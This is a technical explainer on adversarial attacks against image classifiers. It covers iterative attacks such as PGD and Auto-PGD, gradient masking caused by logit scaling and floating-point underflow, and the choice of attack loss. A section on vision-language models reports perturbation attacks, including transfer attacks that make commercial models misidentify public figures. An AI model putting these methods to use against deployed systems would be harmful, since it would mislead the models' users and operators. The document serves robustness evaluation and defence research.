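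Using one step to measure robustness looks dated. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, falls from 81.48% to 17.09% after one step with ε = 0.1, and to 2.00% after ten steps of 0.01. For a small vision transformer in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), the corresponding accuracies under attack are 24.4% and 1.0%. Testing only the one-step attack would therefore greatly overstate the transformer's robustness.

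### When one step misses

The linearised loss uses the slopes at the original image. In a deep network these slopes change as the pixels change, and curvature measures how quickly. When the curvature is high, a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it before the step ends.

Suppose the worked classifier had a hidden unit, u = max(0, x_2 − 0.62), that added 20u to the logit of A. The unit is off at the grey image, so the logits and the input gradient there are the same as before. A single step with ε = 0.15 raises x_2 to 0.65 and switches the unit on. The attack then fails, because A's logit is 2.00 and B's is 1.65. The image (0.35, 0.60, 0.35, 0.35) is within the same budget and does fool the classifier, with a logit of 1.55 for B and 1.40 for A.

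A shorter step of 0.12 would also have worked here, and an attacker can try many values of ε. Carlini and Wagner did this when they compared one-step and iterative attacks on Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They used 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly and searched for the smallest ε at which each attack succeeded, so a failure means that no ε they tried produced the wanted label.

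| Goal | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 100% | 100% |
| A random target class | 2% | 99% |
| The least likely class | 0% | 98% |

For an untargeted attack, one step worked as well as many, with an average perturbation of 0.004 in both cases. Many steps work better when the attacker must reach one particular class out of 1,000. Apart from clipping, all the images a one-step attack can produce lie on a single path from the original, and this path can easily leave the true class without ever entering the target class. The difference was smaller on easier data sets. With random targets, one step succeeded for 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images, while the iterative attack always succeeded.

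This result is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding that logits are nearly linear, because they measured the logits along lines to adversarial examples that a stronger attack had already found. The logits can be nearly linear along such a line even if the gradient's sign at the original image points in a different direction.

Comparing one-step and iterative attacks also gives a rough test for curvature. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) observes that the two would succeed about equally often if the loss were linear enough, but in its CIFAR-10 experiments the gap between their success rates widened during training. In *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020), a network trained on one-step adversarial examples suddenly lost accuracy under an iterative attack, just as the measured curvature jumped. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*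 (2020), the two attacks raise the loss by similar amounts early in such training. Later, sharp curvature near the images makes the linear approximation unreliable, and the one-step attack stops finding the adversarial examples that remain, which is a form of gradient masking.

### Taking many small steps

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every small step. Carlini and Wagner credit Kurakin and colleagues with this refinement, usually called the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image and repeats

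x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇_x L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

α is the step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and then to the range from 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, and the step follows the gradient instead of its sign. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

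With ε = 0.15 and α = 0.05, the attack succeeds despite the extra hidden unit u. Three steps take the image to (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35), the same point the single large step reached, and the label is still A. The attacker then computes a new gradient there, and the slope for x_2 is now strongly negative because u is on. The fourth step darkens x_2 to 0.60. It would also darken the other three pixels to 0.30, but the projection returns them to 0.35. The network labels the resulting image B.

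Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the same update but usually starts at a random point within the budget. (The name comes from minimisation, although an untargeted attack increases the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this version the standard attack. A random start can uncover ways to raise the loss that the gradient at the original image doesn't indicate. Suppose we replace u in the worked classifier with the previous section's hidden unit h, which raises B's logit when x_2 + x_3 exceeds 1.2. A sign attack from the grey image brightens x_2 and darkens x_3, so h never switches on. With ε = 0.15, this attack raises the loss to at most 0.93.

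If the attacker starts at a random point instead, the unit is on for one start in 18. From those starts, following the gradient brightens both pixels and raises the loss to 1.19, the highest value within the budget. With twenty random starts, the attacker has a 68% chance of finding this maximum.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that many random starts led to similarly high losses. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that they took this as a sign that PGD reliably approximates the worst perturbation an attacker can find using gradients. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that the attack has found the maximum. In the example, 17 of the 18 starts end at 0.93. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the attacker's problem is non-convex, so a search can stop at a point that is only the best in its neighbourhood. PGD usually finds a better such point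 than the one-step attack, which often doesn't reach one at all.

The sign step has been proved best only for a single step on a linearised loss, so the proof doesn't settle whether an iterative attack should use the sign. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats this as an empirical choice that matters little in high dimensions. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) analyses a small network and finds that the gain from each step depends partly on how far the perturbation moves. The sign helps here because it moves every pixel by α even when the gradient is tiny, unless the pixel has reached its limit.

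### Letting the attack set its step size

PGD's fixed step size can be too small or too large. Ten steps of 0.01 reach the edge of a budget of 0.1 only if they all go in the same direction. Large steps can overshoot repeatedly. In the worked classifier with the hidden unit u, steps of 0.05 make x_2 alternate between 0.60 and 0.65 from the third step onward, and the label alternates between B and A. An attack that kept only the last image would succeed after ten steps and fail after eleven.

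Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to choose the step size itself, so that the user sets only the number of steps. It begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update also has momentum, which means that it keeps part of the previous movement:

z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇_x L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75(z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾))

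The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η, and the second combines it with the previous movement. At fixed checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early steps have more time to explore. The attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
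- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. In the worked example, this would stop x_2 from alternating and let it settle near 0.62, where B leads A by 0.19, slightly more than the 0.15 at 0.60.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, three step sizes with momentum and three without, on 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It reduced average robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that most often did best. The average improvement is less than one percentage point, but the user no longer has to find a good step size for each model. Croce and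 Hein also made Auto-PGD part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks for testing defences.

### Iterative attacks on current vision models

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and answer in words. They have no single list of logits for the image's class, so attackers differentiate a different number, often the similarity between the model's internal representations of the attacked image and a target image. Backpropagation computes the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels as usual.

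Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, ran a white-box attack of this kind on Qwen3-VL, a model with public weights. They counted a success only if the model named the target object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was. The attack succeeded on 38.2% of 469 image pairs at ε = 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255. For comparison, an iterative attack that maximised the probability of the target's name in the answer stayed at around 24% success even when ε rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Another language model scored the answers, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

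Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of robustness in these models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on 500 questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than the older LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

The weights of most commercial models are secret, so attackers compute gradients on public image encoders and hope that the perturbation also works on the target. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, did this with ordinary PGD at ε = 8/255. They altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for one of the other nine. Four models, including Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the attacker's chosen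 person in 22% to 54%.

*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models at the larger budget of 16/255. It used an iterative attack on five public encoders and counted a success when the commercial model's captions for the attacked and target images were similar enough. Starting from random perturbations, the attack succeeded for 69.1% of image pairs on Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% on Gemini 4 Argon and 31.9% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The attack didn't use the commercial models' weights, so a white-box attack might succeed more often.

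The starting point still matters. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network to propose a first perturbation from the two images, which raised the three success rates to 72.1%, 50.7% and 36.8%. In a three-encoder test on six models with public weights, attacks that took 50 steps from a learned start succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from a random start. The budget mattered much more than the start, as the same three-encoder attack from a random start succeeded only 22.5% of the time at 8/255.

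## Why can a very confident classifier defeat the attack without being more robust?

The logit gradient, p − y, shrinks towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1. A defender can cause this by multiplying every logit by a large constant. This doesn't change the predicted labels, so the same adversarial examples remain, just as close to the image, but an attack on the cross-entropy loss may fail to find them.

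### Scaling the logits

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant α changes the probabilities but keeps the logits in the same order, so the scaled classifier gives every image the same label as the original. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that the two classifiers therefore have the same adversarial examples.

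When the logits are multiplied by α, the ratio of one class's probability to another's becomes exp(α × the difference between their original logits), so the ratio grows exponentially with that difference. In the worked classifier with four pixels, the grey image has logits 2, 1.5 and 0, and the true class, A, has probability 0.574. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this to 0.993. Multiplying them by 100 brings it within 2 × 10⁻²² of 1.

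Logits can grow like this without anyone intending it. Once a classifier labels its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits, without moving the boundary between classes. On the grey image, multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the loss from 0.555 to 0.007.

A classifier's confidence doesn't show how large its logits are. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways. ResNet-50 labelled all three versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their logits were very different.

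### The distance to the boundary

For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has an exact formula. The margin between A and B in the worked classifier is

m = z_A − z_B = 2x_1 − 2x_2 + x_4

Its gradient is (2, −2, 0, 1). A sign step of size ε against this gradient lowers the margin by ε(2 + 2 + 0 + 1), or 5ε. The image reaches the boundary when this equals the original margin of 0.5, so

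ℓ∞ distance = m / Σ_i |∂m/∂x_i| = 0.5 / 5 = 0.1

This matches the tie between A and B that the sign step produced at ε = 0.1. For class C, the difference in logits is 2 and the absolute slopes sum to 4, so that boundary is 0.5 away. The nearest wrong class is therefore B, at a distance of 0.1. For an ℓ2 budget, we divide by the ordinary length of the gradient instead, which is 3 here, so the distance to B is 0.167.

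Scaling the logits by 100 raises the margin to 50 and the sum of absolute slopes to 500, so the distance to the decision boundary is still 50/500 = 0.1. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless we also know how quickly the margin changes with the pixels.

Adding 0.5 to the logit of A, by contrast, would double the margin without changing its gradient. The distance from the grey image to the boundary would rise to 0.2, so no perturbation with ε = 0.15 could change the label. This would make the grey image more robust, but images of B would be 0.1 closer to the boundary with A.

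The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack applies the distance formula to deep networks. At each step, it approximates the network as linear around the current image and uses the formula to find the nearest boundary. It then moves towards that boundary while staying close to the original image. Croce and Hein prove that scaling the logits does not change the attack's result, because the scaling constant cancels. The distance is only an estimate in a deep network.

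### Why exact arithmetic would save the sign step

For a classifier with scaled logits, the input gradient is

∇_x L = α Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇_x z_k − ∇_x z_y)

where z stands for the original logits and p for the probabilities after scaling. The factor α grows, but the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink exponentially, so the gradient soon becomes tiny. With the logits multiplied by 100, the slope for x_1 in the worked example is about −4 × 10⁻²⁰. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would barely move.

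The sign step ignores the size of the slopes. The exact slopes in the worked example have the signs (−, +, −, −) at every scale, so an attacker with perfect arithmetic would take the same step as before. With ε = 0.15 and the logits multiplied by 100, this step gives logits of 140, 165 and 0, and the label becomes B.

In other classifiers, scaling can change some of the signs because it changes the weights of the wrong classes. A large α puts nearly all the weight on the wrong class with the highest logit. That still gives the attacker a useful direction, but the attack fails because computers store numbers with limited precision.

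### Where the computer loses the gradient

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit (single-precision) numbers, which are 2⁻²³ apart just above 1. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from every logit before it computes softmax, so the true class, when it has the largest logit, contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. A wrong class contributes exp(−gap), where the gap is how far its logit is below the largest.

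If only one wrong class matters and the gap exceeds 24 ln 2, or about 16.6, then exp(−gap) is below 2⁻²⁴ and 1 + exp(−gap) rounds to exactly 1. The computed probability of the true class is then 1, and its entry in the logit gradient, p_y − 1, is zero.

The entry for the wrong class stays nonzero at much larger gaps, because the software doesn't have to subtract it from 1. Floating-point formats can store very small numbers accurately by changing the exponent. In single precision, the entry underflows, or becomes zero, at a gap of about 87 on hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, and about 103 on hardware that keeps them.

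| Format | Gap at which p_y − 1 becomes zero | Gap at which a wrong class's entry becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16-bit) | 7.6 | 9.7 to 16.6 |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 16.6 | 87 to 103 |
| Double precision (64-bit) | 36.7 | 708 to 744 |

The two values of 16.6 in the table have different causes. One comes from the rounding limit for 32-bit numbers near 1, and the other from the smallest positive 16-bit number. Both limits happen to equal 2⁻²⁴.

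The worked classifier shows two ways for the attack to fail:

| Logits multiplied by | Exact logit gradient (A, B, C) | Logit gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078) | (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078) |
| 10 | (−0.0067, 0.0067, 2 × 10⁻⁹) | (−0.0067, 0.0067, 2 × 10⁻⁹) |
| 100 | (−2 × 10⁻²², 2 × 10⁻²², 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷) | (0, 2 × 10⁻²², 0) |
| 1,000 | (−7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶⁹) | (0, 0, 0) |

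With the logits multiplied by 100, only B's entry remains in the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The input gradient is then a multiple of B's row in the Jacobian, (0, 2, 1, 0), so the attack brightens x_2 and x_3 and doesn't change x_1 or x_4. With ε = 0.15, the image becomes (0.5, 0.65, 0.65, 0.5) and the logits are 215, 195 and 0, so the label is still A. Brightening x_3 doesn't help the attack because it raises the logits of A and B equally. Darkening x_1 and x_4 would have lowered A's logit.

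Taking more steps doesn't help. The gap is still 20 when x_2 reaches its limit, so A's entry remains zero and each new gradient has the same two nonzero slopes. Random starts help in this example because about 44% of them begin with x_1 and x_4 dark enough for the gap to fall below 16.6 once the attack has brightened x_2. A's entry then becomes nonzero, and the attack can reach B.

When the logits are multiplied by 1,000, every entry of the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts at the grey image returns it unchanged. An evaluator would count the image as robust at ε = 0.15, although its true distance to the decision boundary is 0.1.

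Double precision doesn't fix either attack. At 100 times the original logits, the gap between A and B is 50, which is still large enough to make A's entry zero. At 1,000 times, double precision recovers B's entry but not A's, so the attack takes the same useless step as it did at 100 times in single precision.

### Rescaling real models

Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss undoes the scaling. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which classifies 81.30% of unperturbed test images correctly. At ε = 0.031, Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD, all run on the cross-entropy loss, each left the accuracy at 78.94%. AutoAttack, which includes attacks that don't use cross-entropy, reduced it to 40.22%.

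They then divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images for each divisor. Without division, nearly every entry of the input gradient was zero for correctly classified images. Rescaling alone restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The weights and labels were the same throughout, so the network's apparent robustness had come from the size of its logits.

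*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) reports measurements that explain why such large divisors were useful. In the same network, the gap between the two highest logits was typically in the thousands. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 or 100 still leaves 1,000 or 100, but dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10, which is small enough for single precision to keep the entries for both the true class and its closest rival.

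The network's designers reported a robust accuracy of 43.17% on CIFAR-10, so they were not badly misled about that dataset. An evaluator who runs only the standard attack is at greater risk of being misled.

Croce and Hein found a more extreme case in a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. At ε = 8/255, PGD on cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced it to 12.9% with a step size of ε/10 and 2.5% with a step size of ε/2. Without rescaling, FAB reduced it to 0.3%. Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy was a poor choice for attacking this network, so they attacked their own training loss instead and measured a robust accuracy of 31.4%, which was still far too high.

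Other methods can produce the same problem as a side effect. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied networks that store values with fewer bits to save memory. These networks appeared robust because their gradients vanished. Rescaling the logits, which left the decision boundary unchanged, raised the attacks' success rate to nearly 100%. Carlini and Wagner had earlier found that some attacks on defensive distillation, a training method that enlarges the logits, failed because gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

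Researchers still report robustness that the scale of the logits might explain. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training at a high temperature, which means dividing the logits by a large constant before softmax, gives "enormous robustness" against untargeted gradient attacks. But a network can compensate during training by learning larger logits. If the attacker then leaves the temperature out of the loss, softmax saturates and its derivative is nearly zero. An attack on rescaled logits would help to separate this effect from a real increase in the distance to the boundary.

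### Does rounding also matter at ordinary scales?

Yu and Xu argue that floating-point errors weaken attacks even when the logits are too small to cause underflow. They focus on the relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the correct gradient. Even a tiny error can reverse the sign of a gradient component if the component's correct value is smaller than the error.

The classifier in the worked example has such a slope when its logits are multiplied by 10. The contributions of A and B to the slope for x_3 almost cancel, leaving a true value of −2 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding errors in the two contributions can be larger than this, so the computed sign is unreliable. A wrong sign is harmless here because x_3 doesn't affect the margin between A and B, but a sign attack moves a pixel just as far when its slope is mostly rounding error as when the slope is accurate.

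To test the effect of scale, Yu and Xu modified PGD to rescale the logits before every gradient calculation so that the gap between the top two always equals a chosen number T. The software treats the scaling factor as a constant when it differentiates the loss. They ran 100 steps in half precision on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Once T passed the underflow limit of 16.6, the perturbation was zero and the measured robust accuracy equalled the clean accuracy. The attack was strongest with T near 1 and weakened as T approached zero. Their calculated relative error followed a similar curve.

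They then set T to about 1 and compared this attack with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, running each for 100 steps. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy listed on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a set of attacks that needs much more computation.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, original logits | PGD, T near 1 | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
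| Atzmon, MNIST | 99.35% | 99.28% | 94.67% | 90.85% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.22% | 53.08% |

For the Atzmon network on CIFAR-10, rescaling removes nearly all of the difference between PGD and the strongest attacks. On MNIST it removes only about half, so PGD must also be failing for another reason. Yu and Xu agree that floating-point errors are not the only reason gradient attacks fail.

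The TRADES result is harder to attribute to rounding. The gaps in that network stay below 10, so single precision doesn't erase the true class's entry. Yu and Xu also ran their attack in half, single and double precision, and the result of ordinary PGD hardly changed. They conclude that higher precision is not a solution. But rounding errors are about four trillion times smaller in double precision than in half precision. If rounding were the main obstacle, the attack should have become noticeably stronger.

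A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes which wrong classes the attack pushes the image towards. On the grey image, the original logits give B 82% of the weight among the wrong classes. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces B's share to 54%, so the attack pushes almost equally towards C, although the boundary with C is five times as far away. When an image is close to the boundary, its top two logits are almost equal, and keeping T near 1 means enlarging all the logits. Enlarging them directs more of the gradient towards the nearest wrong class, and would do so even in exact arithmetic.

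Yu and Xu also report that attacks become stronger when more classes contribute to the gradient, but this experiment has the same problem. They removed classes by enlarging the logits until the lowest ones underflowed, which also widened the gaps between the top logits. The attacks with fewer classes may therefore have been weaker because of the missing classes, the wider gaps, or both.

Their analysis also does not account for the first failure in the worked example. Like the formula for ∇_x L above, it combines each wrong class's gradient with the true class's before multiplying by the wrong class's probability. In this form, the gradient keeps its direction until the probability underflows, at a gap of 103 in single precision. But software that computes p_y − 1 separately loses this term at a gap of 16.6. The analysis therefore predicts only a small error at a gap of 50, where the worked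 attack goes wrong.

### Four phases of an attack

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to targeted attacks and to what happens after an attack succeeds. The analysis assumes that the absolute error in the computed gradient is at most a fixed limit, which is 2⁻²³ in single precision. Under this assumption, the attacker minimises the largest possible relative error by choosing the scale that makes the important part of the gradient as large as possible.

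That part is a coefficient times the gradient of a difference between logits. In the table, c is the scaling factor, p_1 is the highest probability after scaling and p_t is the target's probability.

| Attack | Phase | Coefficient | Best scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Label still right | c(1 − p_1) | Moderate |
| Untargeted | Label already wrong | c · p_1 | As large as underflow allows |
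| Targeted | Target not yet reached | c(p_1 − p_t) | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted | Target reached | c(1 − p_1) | Moderate |

In the first phase, a larger scale increases c but reduces 1 − p_1, so an intermediate scale is best. The coefficient is highest when the gap is about 1.28 with two classes, and about 1.21 for the grey image in the worked classifier. Both are close to the value of 1 that Yu and Xu found by experiment.

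The second and third phases behave differently because the class in the loss has a low probability. Suppose the attacker of the worked classifier targets B and minimises its cross-entropy loss. With the logits multiplied by 1,000, p − y is (1, −1, 0), so its first two entries are far from zero. A step against the resulting input gradient with ε = 0.15 darkens x_1 and x_4, brightens x_2, leaves x_3 unchanged and changes the label to B. The software must calculate the logarithm of B's probability directly from the logits, because the probability underflows to zero. Extreme confidence in the true class can therefore stop an untargeted attack without stopping a targeted one.

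The assumption of a fixed absolute error is reasonable for p_y − 1, because p_y is close to 1 and numbers there have a fixed spacing, but not for the small probability of a wrong class. With the worked logits multiplied by 100, an error of 2⁻²³ would be about 600 trillion times as large as B's entry, yet single precision stores that entry correctly to about seven digits. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error in an attack may be far smaller.

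The analysis covers one gradient calculation at a time and treats the gradients of the logit differences as constants. This is reasonable when comparing scales at a single image, since scaling doesn't change the network's weights. In an attack with many steps, the scale affects how each step changes the image and so which gradients the attack computes later, so a more accurate gradient at one step doesn't guarantee a better final image.

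The experiments give the theory only weak support. Yu and colleagues recalculated the best scale at every step and compared this with keeping T at 1. Recalculating never improved the attack by as much as 0.2 percentage points, and it made the attack slightly weaker on both ImageNet networks. They did not run targeted attacks, so they did not test the predictions for those two phases.

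## Which loss should the attacker differentiate?

An attacker can fix cross-entropy by rescaling the logits, or can choose a different loss, which gives a different logit gradient. The table compares four losses on the grey image, whose logits are 2, 1.5 and 0. Here z_(1), z_(2) and z_(3) are the three largest logits in descending order, and Δ is the gap z_(1) − z_(2).

| Loss | Formula | Logit gradient (A, B, C) | Input gradient |
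|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y | (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078) | (−0.774, 0.696, −0.078, −0.504) |
| Margin loss | max_{k≠y} z_k − z_y | (−1, 1, 0) | (−2, 2, 0, −1) |
| DLR | (max_{k≠y} z_k − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)) | (−0.375, 0.5, −0.125) | (−0.875, 1, 0.125, −0.25) |
| MIFPE | Cross-entropy of z / Δ | (−0.279, 0.265, 0.013) | (−0.544, 0.531, −0.013, −0.292) |

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". MIFPE stands for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", Yu and Xu's name for cross-entropy on logits rescaled to a gap of about 1. The MIFPE row gives the gradient with respect to the rescaled logits. For the original logits, every entry doubles because 1/Δ is 2, which doesn't change a sign step.

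The choice of loss hardly matters on this image. The signs of the four input gradients differ only at x_3, which raises the logits of A and B equally, so with ε = 0.15 every sign step makes B's logit 0.25 higher than A's. On other images, the losses lead to different results.

### The margin loss and the classes it leaves out

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Croce and Hein call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used a targeted version. In Robey and colleagues' example, where maximising cross-entropy left the label unchanged, maximising the margin loss produces an adversarial example.

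The margin loss's logit gradient also keeps its size when the classifier is very confident. When the logits in the worked example were multiplied by 1,000, the cross-entropy gradient was zero, but the margin loss still gives (−1, 1, 0) and the sign step still changes the label to B. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the margin loss, but the loss does scale with the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too. In single precision, the scale would have to approach the format's limits, near 10³⁸.

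The margin loss can fail because it gives no weight to any wrong class except the runner-up. For the image (0.6, 0.05, 0.2, 0.2), the worked classifier gives logits of 1.6, 0.3 and 0.4, so the runner-up is C. But C can never beat A, because z_A − z_C is x_1 + x_3 + 2x_4 and no pixel value is negative. With ε = 0.28, an attack on the margin loss darkens x_1, x_3 and x_4 as far as it can, and A still leads C by 0.32. Cross-entropy gives B and C similar weights, 0.173 and 0.191, so its gradient also brightens x_2. One sign step reaches (0.32, 0.33, 0, 0), where B beats A by 0.66 to 0.64. The margin attack would also succeed from a random start at which B was already ahead of C.

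The class that the margin loss selects can also change from step to step. This is a particular problem for the targeted version, max_{k≠t} z_k − z_t, which the attacker minimises to make class t win. Suppose the attacker targets C from the grey image with steps of 0.1 and a large budget. Two steps lower x_1 from 0.5 to 0.3 to reduce A's logit, which leaves B with the highest logit. The next step reduces B's logit instead and raises x_1 to 0.4, which makes A's logit the highest again. x_1 then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4 for several steps. Cross-entropy for class C would weight A and B by their probabilities, so its gradient would change gradually.

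### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks. Each attack minimised the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the objective, and they searched for the best c for each image. The table gives their MNIST results on 1,000 random instances. These attacks kept pixels between 0 and 1 using the same method as their final ℓ2 attack. They found the same ranking on CIFAR-10.

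| Objective | Computed from | Random target: success | Mean ℓ2 size | Hardest target: success | Mean ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy for the target | Probabilities | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| f2: margin, cut off at 0 | Probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| f3: smoothed margin | Probabilities | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| f4: 0.5 − p_t, cut off at 0 | Probabilities | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
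| f5: logarithm of p_t | Probabilities | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| f6: margin, cut off at 0 | Logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| f7: smoothed margin | Logits | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The mean sizes cover successful attacks only, so the small values for f2, f3 and f4 come from the easier images.

The clearest comparison is between f2 and f6, which apply the same formula to probabilities and to logits. Using logits raised the success rate from 44% to 100%. Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to the constant c. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost flat, so c must be huge for the attack to change the image. The slope becomes much steeper as the image approaches the target class, and the same c then makes the loss far outweigh the penalty on the perturbation's size. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest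 adversarial example. For f4, the average c was about a million.

They also call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although it always succeeded and needed perturbations only 25% larger than f6 did. This result is hard to interpret. The published formula for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The natural correction, −ln(2p_t), is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant, so f1 and f5 should have had the same gradient and performed alike. Flatness also doesn't explain cross-entropy's ranking, because the target's entry in the logit gradient is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the target is unlikely. The experiment strongly supports using logits instead of raw probabilities, but it is much weaker evidence against targeted cross-entropy.

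Carlini and Wagner built their attack on f6 with one change:

f = max(max_{k≠t} z_k − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the logit gradient becomes zero as soon as the target leads, and the attack then only shrinks the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ.

### Dividing by a difference of logits

Croce and Hein designed DLR so that adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change it. These operations don't change the predicted label either. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and on the grey image it is −0.5/2, or −0.25.

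The DLR loss's denominator contributes to the gradient. Lowering the third logit enlarges the denominator and brings the ratio closer to zero, which explains C's entry of −0.125. Croce and Hein intended the loss to be higher when the runner-up is close to the true class and the third class is further behind. But the loss can then rise without much progress towards a wrong label. On the image (0.6, 0.05, 0.2, 0.2), the third class is B, the only class that can beat A. The DLR gradient brightens x_1 and darkens x_2, the opposite of what the attacker needs. The loss rises from −0.92 to −0.50 and stops there, with x_2, x_3 and x_4 at zero and A's logit exactly twice C's. DLR also needs at least three classes, because a classifier with two has no third logit.

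The same two operations do not affect MIFPE, because multiplying the logits multiplies Δ by the same factor. MIFPE keeps every class in the gradient and weights each according to how far it trails relative to the runner-up. On the grey image, B gets 95% of the weight among the wrong classes, compared with 82% under ordinary cross-entropy. On the second image, where B and C are almost level, B gets 48%, and one sign step with ε = 0.28 succeeds. As the gap to one wrong class closes and the others stay behind, the other weights shrink towards zero and the logit gradient approaches a multiple of (−1, 1, 0), so MIFPE behaves like the margin loss near such a boundary.

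The software must treat Δ as a constant when it differentiates, which programmers call detaching Δ. Otherwise the gap between the top two rescaled logits is Δ/Δ, which is 1 whatever the pixels are. With two classes, the loss would always be ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.313, and its gradient would be zero. With the three classes of the worked example, only C's position relative to A and B could change the loss, and the logit gradient would be (0.079, −0.106, 0.026). An attacker following this gradient would raise A's logit and lower B's, and a sign step of 0.15 would increase A's lead from 0.5 to 1.25.

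### When the terms of a loss cancel

The gradient of the margin loss is the gradient of the rival's logit minus the gradient of the true class's logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes the case where these two terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger. The larger term alone then determines the direction of the combined gradient, even if following the smaller one would have led to an adversarial example.

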